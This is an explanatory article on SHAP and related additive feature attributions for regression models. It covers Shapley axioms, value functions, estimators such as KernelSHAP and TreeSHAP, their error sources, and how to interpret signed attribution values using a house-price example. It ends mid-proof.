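# SHAP and other additive feature attributions for regression models: what their signed values mean and how far to trust them

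## What does an additive attribution say about a regression prediction?

Additive feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of statistical and machine-learning models. They assign a signed number to each model input, and these numbers plus a starting value add up to the prediction, exactly or approximately. The best known is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Analysts mostly use these methods on models that are too complex to interpret directly, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees.

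A regression model is a function that takes some inputs and returns a quantity: a price, a blood pressure, tomorrow's demand for electricity. The inputs are its features. Take a toy model of house prices with two of them, floor area in square metres and distance from the city centre in kilometres:

price = 10 + 2 × area − (0.1 × area − 8) × distance

The price is in thousands of euros. For any house over 80 square metres and within 20 kilometres of the centre, more area raises the prediction and more distance lowers it, and each kilometre lowers it more for a large house than for a small one. The model predicts 230 for a house of 140 square metres that is 10 kilometres from the centre.

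Whether a prediction of 230 thousand euros is high or low depends on the cases used for comparison, called the background data. The model's average prediction over these cases is the baseline. Suppose the background data are four houses, one for each combination of an area of 90 or 110 square metres and a distance of 3 or 7 kilometres. The model predicts 187, 183, 221 and 209 for them, so the baseline is 200. The prediction of 230 is 30 thousand euros above the baseline, and an additive attribution divides that difference between area and distance.

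The general form comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They treat the explanation as a small model in its own right, one that stands in for the real model at a single case:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the baseline, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, in the units of the prediction. When every feature is present, g should equal the prediction or come close to it. If g equals the prediction exactly, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and the method has additivity. Other papers call this property efficiency, completeness or local accuracy.

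### From four predictions to two attributions

The toy formula can't return a prediction without both an area and a distance, and most real models likewise need a value for every feature. To switch a feature off, the analyst therefore has to supply a value function v(S), which defines what the model is taken to predict when only the features in the set S are available.

One common rule fills the gaps from the background data. To get the value for area alone, set the area to 140 in each of the four background houses, leave their distances as they are, and average the predictions. At 3 kilometres the model returns 272 and at 7 kilometres 248, which makes 260 on average. For distance alone, set every distance to 10 and keep the areas; the predictions are 180 and 200, and the average is 190. Write A for area and B for distance, and the value function has four entries: 200 with nothing known,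 260 with A known, 190 with B known, 230 with both. (Filling gaps without regard to the known features gives marginal SHAP, while filling them from their distribution given the known ones gives conditional SHAP; the two can differ once features are correlated.)

Now let the features arrive one at a time and credit each with the change it brings.

| Order of arrival | A (area) | B (distance) | Sum |
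|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 260 − 200 = +60 | 230 − 260 = −30 | +30 |
| B, then A | 230 − 190 = +40 | 190 − 200 = −10 | +30 |
| Average | +50 | −20 | +30 |

The bottom row gives the Shapley values, +50 for area and −20 for distance, which sum to the 30 being explained. The 50 is the average of what area adds before the distance is known and what it adds afterward. Area does not add exactly 50 in either order.

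With n features there are n! possible orders, and the formula is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where the sum runs over all the orders and P is the set of features that come before i in a given order. Additivity follows at once, because within each order the steps lead from v of the empty set to v of the full set with nothing left over. An equivalent version sums over sets instead of orders and gives each set S that lacks feature i the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. Ten features already mean 1,024 sets and more than 3.6 million orders, so software for larger models relies on shortcuts or on sampling.

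A simpler procedure would blank out one feature at a time and record how much the prediction drops. In the house example, that gives area 230 − 190 = +40 and distance 230 − 260 = −30. These sum to 10, which leaves 20 thousand euros unexplained. The procedure does worse when features are redundant, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) showed in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either input leaves the answer certain to be 1, so a one-at-a-time method gives both inputs zero. Hiding both lowers the chance of a 1 to 3/4. The two inputs together account for a rise of 1/4, and the Shapley formula gives each of them 1/8.

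### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Shapley's case for averaging over orders starts from properties that a division ought to have, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko state as four axioms. *Efficiency* is the game-theoretic name for additivity. *Symmetry* requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither. The *dummy* axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. *Linearity* requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko confusingly call this last axiom "additivity", though it is unrelated to attributions summing to a prediction. Shapley's own list has three axioms, with the dummy property included in efficiency, according to Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

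The formula above is provably the only rule that satisfies all four properties. The two-feature case shows why. Measured from its starting point of 200, the value function is the sum of three pieces: +60 whenever A is present, −10 whenever B is present, and −20 only when both are, for a total of 30 with both present. In the piece that depends on A alone, B is a dummy and gets zero, so by efficiency A gets the full 60. In the same way, B gets −10 from its own piece. A and B are interchangeable in the joint piece, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets −10. By linearity, the attributions from the three pieces add up to 50 for A and −20 for B. The four properties determine every step, so no other attribution is possible. The same argument works with more features, using a piece for every subset.

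Additivity alone does not determine how much each feature gets. Suppose the order "A first" has a probability p other than one half. Area then gets 40 + 20p and distance gets −10 − 20p, and the two still sum to 30 for every p. As Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) point out in *Beyond Shapley Values*, any probability distribution over the orders yields an additive attribution, and only the uniform one yields Shapley's. They regard efficiency as the one axiom that clearly matters for explaining a prediction, because it ties the numbers to the quantity under study. The other axioms made sense for players in a game, but it is debatable whether they should apply to features. Some researchers already weight the orders to reflect what they believe about causes among the features.

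Most users of SHAP know a different version of the theorem. Lundberg and Lee replaced the classical list with local accuracy (additivity again), missingness (a feature absent from the case gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every set grows or stays the same, its attribution must not fall. They built on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry, but they wrongly held that symmetry was redundant in their setting. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave as a counterexample a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. This rule satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but for a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the case at hand and nearly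 always 0 elsewhere, it gives almost everything to whichever feature comes last, while Shapley's formula gives a third to each. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave another counterexample and a full proof of the theorem with symmetry restored. Restoring symmetry changes no SHAP values, because Shapley's formula was already symmetric.

A more serious limit is that every version of the theorem starts from a value function, and a model does not come with one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and a value function that replaces absent features with zero. If the data code men as 0, being male gets an attribution of 0. If men are instead coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the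 same, being male gets −10. Both results satisfy all the axioms. They differ only because the recoding changed what zero stands for, and using each feature's average as the baseline would have removed the discrepancy.

The total that the attributions divide can also depend on how the average prediction is computed. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two features, with background data in which both are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. The average prediction over those rows is 0.5. Some implementations instead draw each feature separately from its own distribution, which mixes values from different rows and lowers the average to 0.25. When both features equal 1, the prediction is 1, so the attributions must sum to 0.5 under the first procedure and 0.75 under the second.

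The sign of an attribution can also depend on the scale of the output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that attributions for the same model can disagree in sign, and about which feature matters most, depending on whether one explains a probability or its log-odds. The same can happen in regression with price and log price. For example, a model with a single feature might predict 100 and 400 euros for two background houses and 220 for the house of interest. In euros, the baseline is 250 and the feature gets −30. On the logarithmic scale, the baseline is the average of log 100 and log 400, which is log 200, and the feature gets log 220 − log 200, or about +0.095. The signs differ because 220 is below the arithmetic mean of the background predictions but above their geometric mean.

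Il Idrissi and colleagues distinguish the choice of value function from the choice of a rule for condensing its 2ⁿ entries into n numbers, and the axioms govern only the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and say the existence of many value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, because once an analyst has fixed and defended a value function, the theorem shows that only one division meets the axioms. But the theorem cannot single out one attribution as the only one for a model. Trusting a particular SHAP plot because it is "the unique fair solution" overlooks the choice of value function, where most of the analyst's discretion lies.

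### How the method reached regression models

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper concerned cooperative games, in which v(S) is what a group S of players can earn by working together. Statisticians applied the idea to linear regression, where correlated predictors share their explanatory power and no obvious rule divides it. They let v(S) be the R² of a regression refitted with only the predictors in S, and split the full model's R² by Shapley's formula. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that the regression accounts for. Sundararajan and Najmi cite work of this kind from 1980 onwards. This method gives one number per predictor for the whole dataset and does not explain individual predictions.

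Štrumbelj and Kononenko moved the formula to single predictions. An earlier version of their method retrained the model on every subset of features. The 2010 paper dropped the retraining: it keeps the one trained model and averages its output over all possible values of the hidden features, treating those values as equally likely. The paper dealt only with classifiers, but nothing in the arithmetic depends on that. A 2014 follow-up by the same two researchers contained, by Lundberg and Lee's account, the result that regression users meet most often. For a linear model with coefficients w, if one ignores dependence among the features, the attribution of feature i is

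φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose a linear model of house prices adds €2,000 per square metre, and the average house is 100 square metres. A house of 140 square metres then gets an attribution of +€80,000 for its area. Multiplying the coefficient by the raw area would give +€280,000, which implicitly compares the house with one of zero area.

Lundberg and Lee (2016) sketched their unification in a short precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. Their 2017 paper showed that six existing methods fit the additive form with the switches. Three of them already used Shapley's formula, and the other three were LIME and two techniques for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They defined SHAP as the Shapley values of a particular value function, the expected prediction given the known features. Because that expectation is hard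 to compute, they suggested approximating it as if the features were independent. Open-source software followed, and its use spread. By October 2025, the 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations, according to van Batenburg.

### One prediction and the whole dataset

The attributions so far are local, because they explain the prediction for a single house. Analysts often want a global ranking of features too, and they usually get one by computing local values for many cases and averaging the magnitudes for each feature. For example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, trained a model on it, ranked the genes this way and checked how many of the 40 were near the top.

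The four background houses show what the averaging does. Their own Shapley values, computed against the same baseline of 200, are these:

| House | Prediction | Area | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m², 3 km | 187 | −16 | +3 |
| 90 m², 7 km | 183 | −14 | −3 |
| 110 m², 3 km | 221 | +16 | +5 |
| 110 m², 7 km | 209 | +14 | −5 |
| Signed average | | 0 | 0 |
| Average magnitude | | 15 | 4 |

Positive and negative SHAP values cancel when averaged, so people rank features by the average magnitude instead. This gives area a global importance of 15 and distance 4, which are reasonable measures of how far each feature typically moves the prediction from the baseline. But averaging magnitudes discards the sign. Area would also get 15 in a model where each extra square metre lowered the price by as much as it raises it in this one. A bar chart of global SHAP importance therefore cannot support a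 claim such as "larger houses get higher predictions", which requires comparing the local SHAP values with the feature's own values.

Global importance in this sense also does not measure accuracy. The average magnitude depends only on the model's outputs, and the table contains no actual sale prices, so a badly wrong model can have large SHAP values throughout. An R² split, by contrast, depends on how well the model fits the outcomes.

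### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Shapley's formula is one way to compute an additive attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the others and classify them by the choices they depend on, including the value function. LIME requires choosing which inputs count as near the case being explained, and Integrated Gradients requires choosing a reference input and a path from it to that case.

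LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the behaviour of the complex model around one case, and uses its coefficients as the attributions. In Lundberg and Lee's description, it generates variants of the case by switching features off, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then finds the linear model that minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty for complexity. The intercept and attributions need not add up to the original model's prediction. In the house example, suppose the variant with both features has weight 1, those with one feature have weight 0.5, and the one with neither has weight 0.2. With no penalty, the best-fitting linear model starts at 210 and assigns +46 to area and −24 to distance. These coefficients sum to 22 instead of 30, and the linear model predicts 232 where the original predicts 230. It cannot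 fit all four points exactly, because distance lowers the prediction more for a large house than for a small one, and the weights determine how the error is distributed among them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with one specific set of weights and no penalty, the same regression returns the Shapley values exactly. LIME's default weights are chosen heuristically and do not give this result.

Integrated Gradients belongs to models with a well-defined gradient, neural networks above all. It starts from a single reference input x′ and moves in a straight line to the case x, adding up the slope for each feature along the way:

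IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), so additivity holds with the prediction for the reference input as the baseline. Averaging over many reference inputs makes the baseline the average prediction over background data again. For the house, with a reference of 100 square metres and 5 kilometres, the attributions are +50 and −20, the same as the Shapley values.

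That agreement is specific to this model. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two methods on the cube of a sum, (x₁ + x₂)³, at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1 with a reference of zero. The prediction is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley formula with absent features set to zero gives 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to the prediction, and each method has its own uniqueness theorem. Both theorems assume linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and indifference to units of measurement. The theorem for Integrated Gradients also requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the reference is zero. The Shapley theorem instead requires that, if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi find the proportional split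 "a bit more principled" in this example. They also note that Integrated Gradients follows a straight path through blends of the reference and the case, whereas the Shapley formula evaluates the model on inputs that take some features from one and some from the other, which can be less realistic. Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, so it cannot be applied to tree ensembles, which are among the most common models for tabular data.

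## How are the values computed, and how much error does computation add?

Each additional feature doubles the number of entries in the value function. A model with 20 features has about a million entries, and under marginal SHAP each one is an average over the background data. Explaining one house against 100 background houses would therefore take about 100 million predictions, or more than 100 billion with 30 features. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast for every value function.

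Software avoids evaluating every set either by sampling sets at random, which works for any model, or by exploiting the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree. Sampling still takes a lot of computation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions of a credit model, using up to 1,024 sets and 100 background rows for each prediction.

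### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling draws m random orders of the features and averages each feature's changes over those orders instead of all n!. The estimates are unbiased, so over many repetitions they average out to the exact Shapley values. They also add up to the prediction minus the baseline however many orders are drawn, even one, so a correct total doesn't show that the program has drawn enough.

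In the house example, area adds 60 thousand euros in one order and 40 thousand in the other, so an estimate from a single random order misses the exact value of 50 thousand by 10 thousand. The average over m independent random orders has a standard error of 10/√m thousand euros. With 25 orders, the standard error is 2 thousand, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 4 thousand. Halving the width of that interval takes 100 orders. The standard error of any average of independent draws from a distribution with finite variance shrinks at the same 1/√m rate.

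Following each order with its reverse reduces the error and adds little computation. For the house, one such pair gives 60 and 40, which average to 50. This removes all the error when features interact only in pairs, because a joint effect of two features goes to whichever arrives later, and reversing the order gives it to the other one. Interactions among three or more features leave some error. Another variant estimates each feature's value separately and uses more draws for the features whose recorded changes vary most.

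### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses the weighted regression that, as Lundberg and Lee proved, returns the Shapley values exactly when it covers every set. It minimises

Σ W(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over sets of features and the inner one over the features in S. For n features, the weights are

W(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

and C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. In practice that means the fit has to match both exactly: φ₀ must be the baseline, and the attributions must sum to the prediction minus the baseline.

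For the house, that leaves the two single-feature sets, which have equal weights. Area alone raises the value by 60 and distance alone lowers it by 10, so the regression fits attributions as close as possible to +60 and −10, subject to a required total of 30. Since +60 and −10 sum to 50, the least-squares solution subtracts 10 from each, which gives the Shapley values, +50 and −20.

With ten features, a set of one feature has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP usually draws sets with probabilities proportional to these weights, evaluates the value function for each set and solves the regression on that sample. Every evaluation therefore helps to estimate every attribution. If the value function is exactly additive, the attributions are exact once the sample contains enough different sets.

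Chen and colleagues compared the sampling methods on boosted-tree models. KernelSHAP with paired sampling, which evaluates each set together with its complement, converged fastest on the datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that concentrate their draws on the most variable features did better. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset slowed the other methods more than these, probably because the others kept evaluating features whose contribution was always zero.

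### Newer estimators and their errors

Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter published in 2025, draws sets differently from KernelSHAP, whose weights favour very small and very large sets. According to *RelShap* (2026), Leverage SHAP first picks a set size, with roughly equal probability for each, and then picks a random set of that size. It reweights the regression to correct for the changed probabilities.

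*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) proposes a method called Regression MSR. It fits a simpler model to the sampled entries of the value function and computes that model's Shapley values exactly. It then uses the sampled sets to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the value function and the simpler model, and adds them to the exact values. The closer the simpler model is to the value function, the less is left to estimate by sampling. In the version called Tree MSR, the simpler model is an ensemble of decision trees, and the correction uses only sets held out when the trees were fitted, which keeps the estimates unbiased.

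The experiments measure only sampling error, because they compare each case with a single fixed reference case and the exact attributions are known. The table gives the typical error with 40 evaluations per feature, as a percentage of the overall size of the attributions (the square root of the mean relative squared error). The first four rows are regression datasets.

| Dataset | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Tree MSR |
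|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Estate | 0.014% | 0.015% | 0.011% | 0.014% |
| Communities | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Forest Fires | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Bike Sharing | 7.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| All eight datasets | 3.8% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The error depends more on the dataset than on the estimator. Every method is practically exact on Real Estate, while KernelSHAP is off by about 5% on Bike Sharing. An error of that size is harmless for the largest attributions, but an attribution only a twentieth of the overall size could come out with the wrong sign. With very few evaluations, Tree MSR loses its advantage because its trees fit poorly, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

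*PolySHAP* (2026) extends KernelSHAP's regression with terms for interactions between features. This lets the regression represent value functions that are far from additive, but each extra term adds a coefficient to estimate, and including every pair among 20 features would add 190.

The theory favours leverage sampling less clearly than the experiments do. *Adalina* (2026) derives how many evaluations guarantee an error below ε at a given confidence level for an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. The number grows in proportion to n log n / ε² under either sampling scheme, and the constant in the bound is larger for leverage sampling. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a sample of order n log² n is enough for all but the leading 1/√m term of the error to be negligible with Leverage SHAP, against n log⁴ n with KernelSHAP.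 Both papers give upper bounds, so neither establishes which method is more accurate on a particular model.

### Confidence intervals

Permutation sampling gives a confidence interval with little extra computation, because the standard error comes from how much the change in prediction from adding a feature varies across independent orders. If each order is paired with its reverse, the average of each pair counts as one draw.

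Estimating KernelSHAP's error takes more theory, because a single regression produces all its attributions. *Shapley Values* (2025) derives how the estimates behave in large samples and checks the result on a nonlinear value function with four features, where evaluating 14 sets gives the exact answer. According to Chen and colleagues, some software estimates the variance as it runs and stops once the variance falls below a chosen threshold. In 2021, Slack and colleagues proposed a Bayesian version that attaches credible intervals to the attributions, though Hwang and colleagues point out that its evaluation did not cover changes in feature rankings.

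These intervals usually describe only the error from sampling sets or orders. An interval of 46 to 54 for area shows how close the estimate probably is to 50, the exact answer for those four background houses. Four different houses would have a different exact answer, and the interval doesn't account for that or for bias. KernelSHAP has a regularised version that reduces noise by shrinking small attributions, often to exactly zero. Hwang and colleagues used it on a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, keeping ten nonzero attributions per explanation. On average, the features shared by two runs made up only about 35% of the features that appeared in either run. A zero in such an output may just mean that the feature wasn't among those kept in that run.

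### Two versions of TreeSHAP

For tree ensembles, a program can compute Shapley values without sampling sets of features. A decision tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds a number, and the ensemble adds up the numbers from its trees. Because Shapley values are linear, the program can compute them for each tree separately and add the results. TreeSHAP does this in two ways, which can give different values.

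The version that uses background data, called interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal SHAP exactly for the background rows it receives. It compares the explained case with one background row at a time. Take a leaf with value c, and suppose that a of the features on the path to it meet the path's conditions only in the explained case, while b features meet them only in the background row. A mixture of the two cases reaches the leaf exactly when all of the a features are present and all of the b features are absent. By counting orders, each of the a features then gets

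c × (a − 1)! × b! / (a + b)!

and each of the b features gets

−c × a! × (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Features that satisfy the conditions in both cases get no credit from this leaf. If some feature satisfies them in neither case, no mixture can reach the leaf. The program adds these amounts over all leaves and trees, then averages the totals over the background rows. The running time grows with the number of trees, leaves and background rows, instead of doubling with each added feature.

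Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the counts of training cases stored at each split, so it needs no background data. If the feature at a split is present, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained case would take. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. This method was intended to approximate conditional SHAP.

A small tree shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the model predicts prices in thousands of euros: 100 for any house far from the centre, 200 for a small house near it and 220 for a large house near it. Of ten training houses, four are small and near, one is large and near, one is small and far, and four are large and far. The baseline is the average prediction for these houses, 152. The prediction for a small house near the centre is 48 above the baseline, and this difference is divided between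 size and location.

Two different trees can compute this function. One splits on distance first and then, for near houses, on area. The other splits on area first and then on distance in both branches. The table shows the value function when one feature is known, and the resulting attributions. The last row uses the exact averages over the training houses that share the known feature's value, as conditional SHAP requires.

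| Method | Value, area known | Value, distance known | Area | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, distance split first | 150 | 204 | −3 | +51 |
| Path-dependent, area split first | 180 | 210 | +9 | +39 |
| Background data, either tree | 150 | 210 | −6 | +54 |
| Exact conditional averages | 180 | 204 | +12 | +36 |

The path-dependent version gives area −3 or +9 depending on which feature is at the top of the tree, although the predictions are identical for every possible house. This happens because the top split weights its branches by the shares of all the training houses, while a lower split uses only the houses that reach it. With distance at the top, the calculation for area alone gives the "far" branch half the weight, even though only one of the five small houses is far away. With area at the top, it gives that branch the correct weight of one fifth. The path-dependent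 version therefore accounts for the correlation between the features at some splits and ignores it at others.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show this problem with two trees that compute the same function. A training algorithm could almost equally well have produced either tree, because their first splits reduce the variance by nearly the same amount. For inputs in a region holding 27% of the data, one tree gives the two features about −0.49 and −0.25, and the other about −0.29 and −0.45, which reverses their ranking. More training data does not fix this, because the path-dependent values in general converge to neither marginal nor conditional SHAP, although they do match marginal SHAP when the features are independent.

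The path-dependent version is therefore hard to defend as a description of the model's input-output behaviour, although it's fast and convenient. Correlated features raise the separate question of whether marginal or conditional SHAP is the better target, but an analyst should at least know which one the software estimates.

### The effect of the background data

An exact algorithm still has error if its background rows are a small sample of a larger population. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error of marginal SHAP typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of rows, so using sixteen times as many rows cuts the root mean squared error to a quarter.

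In the linear house-price model, the attribution for area is €2,000 for each square metre above the background average. Suppose areas have a standard deviation of 30 square metres. The average of 100 randomly chosen houses then has a standard error of 3 square metres, which gives the attribution a standard error of €6,000. This error is small for a house 40 square metres above the average, whose attribution is €80,000. For a house 2 square metres above it, the attribution is only €4,000, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. With 1,600 background houses, the standard error falls to €1,500. Checking that the baseline and attributions sum to the prediction would not reveal this error, because the baseline shifts with the background and the sum stays correct.

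Hwang and colleagues measured such shifts by keeping a trained model fixed and rerunning SHAP with five different random backgrounds. All their models are classifiers, so the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to regression, but the mechanism does. On the credit dataset, which has ten features, their budget of 1,024 feature sets covered every possible set, so the background was the main thing that varied. With a transformer network and 100 background rows, two runs disagreed about the top three features in 49% of comparisons, which fell to 19% with 1,600 rows. At 100 rows, even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons, against 4% and 6% on two smaller datasets.

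Despite those rates, most changes in the attributions themselves were small. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a slight shift can reorder them, so a signed value with an error range is more informative than a rank. But some individual explanations changed a lot. For one loan applicant with a predicted 94% probability of being a bad risk, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 over five runs.

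The same experiments partly separate the variation caused by choosing background rows from the variation caused by sampling feature sets. Another credit dataset has 16 features, so 1,024 sets are less than 2% of the total. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, which removed the random choice of rows, the top three features still differed in roughly 9 to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks. The remedy was to evaluate more sets, because more background rows could not have helped. Retraining the model also causes variation, which neither more background rows nor more sets would reduce.

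A popular shortcut is to use a few representative cases, found by k-means clustering, as the background instead of the full training data. Chen and colleagues recommend clustering when the background has to be small, because it covers the data better than a small random sample. Hwang and colleagues found that clustering made reruns agree closely, but on the ten-feature credit dataset its values were about three to eight times as far from the full-background values as those from random samples of the same size. Clustering changes the background distribution and therefore the quantity being estimated, so reruns can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

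### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist because they argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them. To reproduce a SHAP value for a regression model, another analyst would need the fitted model, the case itself, and at least the following.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Software | The package and its version, since defaults can change |
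| Algorithm | The estimator, including which form of TreeSHAP, and any regularisation |
| Background data | The actual rows, how many there are and how they were chosen |
| Output scale | For example euros, log euros or a model's raw score |
| Number of samples | How many orders or sets, the random seeds, and the spread over repeated runs |

Published studies often report some of these details. Yin, Lu and Mei (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, give more than many do. They state that they used DeepExplainer, an approximate SHAP method for neural networks, with 200 randomly drawn background rows and attributions in log-odds. But their formula defines the value function as a conditional expectation, whereas DeepExplainer with randomly drawn rows is meant to estimate marginal SHAP. They also call path-dependent TreeSHAP "interventional", which is the usual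 name for the version that uses background data. It's safer to report the exact setting passed to the software. In the SHAP package that Filom and colleagues describe, the option feature_perturbation selects the form of TreeSHAP. The default at the time was the background-data version, and the documentation recommended 100 to 1,000 background rows.

Setting a random seed helps make results reproducible, but it may not control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed setting did not affect which sets the software sampled. Saving the background rows and attributions, and repeating the calculation a few times, gives later readers results to compare with their own, even if they can't reproduce the original run exactly.

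## What does a positive or negative value mean?

A positive attribution means that a feature raises the prediction relative to the baseline, on average over the possible orders of adding features, and a negative one means that it lowers it. Researchers often describe this more loosely. *Connection between galaxy morphology and dark-matter halo structure II* (2025), which uses SHAP to interpret a random-forest regression, says the values capture "both the direction and strength of a feature's effect". It then explains that the increases and decreases are relative to a baseline, but a reader who remembers only the word "direction" will probably misread a positive value as meaning that a higher feature value gives a higher prediction.

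Even in a linear regression, the sign of a feature's attribution can differ from the sign of its slope, which is the rate at which the prediction changes as that feature rises and the others stay fixed.

In section one, the attribution of a feature in a linear model was its coefficient times its distance from the average. To see why, write the model as f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let μᵢ be the average of feature i in the background data. Averaging the predictions over the background rows then gives the same result as filling in the averages themselves:

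v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (features in S) + Σ wⱼμⱼ (features not in S)

When feature i arrives, wᵢμᵢ turns into wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The step has the same size in every order, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Chen and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this holds even when the features are dependent, because marginal SHAP breaks the link between known and unknown features.

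Suppose the model adds €2,000 to the predicted price per square metre and the background houses average 120 square metres. For a house of 100 square metres, the attribution for area is €2,000 × (100 − 120) = −€40,000. It is negative only because the house is smaller than that average; each extra square metre still raises the predicted price by €2,000.

In a linear model, the sign of an attribution is the product of two signs, that of the coefficient and that of the feature's difference from its background average. A negative attribution can come from a below-average value of a feature with a positive coefficient or an above-average value of a feature with a negative one. An attribution of zero can mean that the coefficient is zero or that the feature equals its background average. If the average area is 120 square metres, a house of exactly that size gets zero for area, however strongly the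 model depends on area.

For example, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a model to data on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease will have progressed after a year. Its coefficient for body mass index is 399, on a scale where the average patient is at zero, so a patient at −0.05 gets an attribution of about −20 for body mass index. The attribution is negative because this patient's body mass index is below average. A doctor who took the minus sign to mean that a higher body mass index lowers the prediction would be wrong, because the coefficient is positive.

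### The choice of reference group

If the background houses average 80 square metres instead of 120, the same house gets +40 thousand euros for its area, even though the model is unchanged. The attribution now helps explain, for example, why the prediction is above that of a typical flat, rather than why it is below that of a typical detached house.

For a linear model, replacing the background shifts the area attribution of every house by the same amount, here 80 thousand euros. Because this moves the zero point, an attribution's sign can change, but the differences between houses stay the same. A house of 140 square metres gets 80 thousand euros more for its area than one of 100 square metres, whichever background the analyst uses.

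An analyst can choose the reference case to suit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They suggest a reference case that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Age then gets a value of zero, because replacing it with the same age never changes the prediction, and the whole difference between the two predictions goes to features the applicant can change, such as education. They concede that someone has to choose the reference and keep it in mind when reading the result, and that often no single reference is compelling.

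Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, makes a similar suggestion for explaining changes over time. For example, if a borrower's predicted risk has gone up since last month, the reference would be that borrower's record from last month. With this reference, one more missed payment cannot get a negative value if the model's predicted risk always rises with the number of missed payments.

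Default baselines in software rarely fit the question closely. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither zero nor the average of each feature is always a good reference. Averaging may produce a house with 0.6 of a garage, and setting every feature to zero produces one with no floor area. A background made of real rows avoids these unrealistic references, but someone still has to choose the rows, and readers can't interpret the signs without knowing which rows were used.

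### If the model always rises with a feature

Some models are designed so that the prediction never falls when a particular feature rises. A lender, for example, may require that another missed payment never lowers the predicted risk of default, whatever the rest of the application contains. In such a model, raising the feature's value in the case being explained never lowers the feature's marginal SHAP value. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property demand monotonicity, and it is the property that distinguishes Shapley's formula from Integrated Gradients in their uniqueness theorems.

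The proof, which Chen gives for a single reference case, takes a few lines. In any order, the step credited to area is

f(area of this house, other features) − f(area of the reference, other features)

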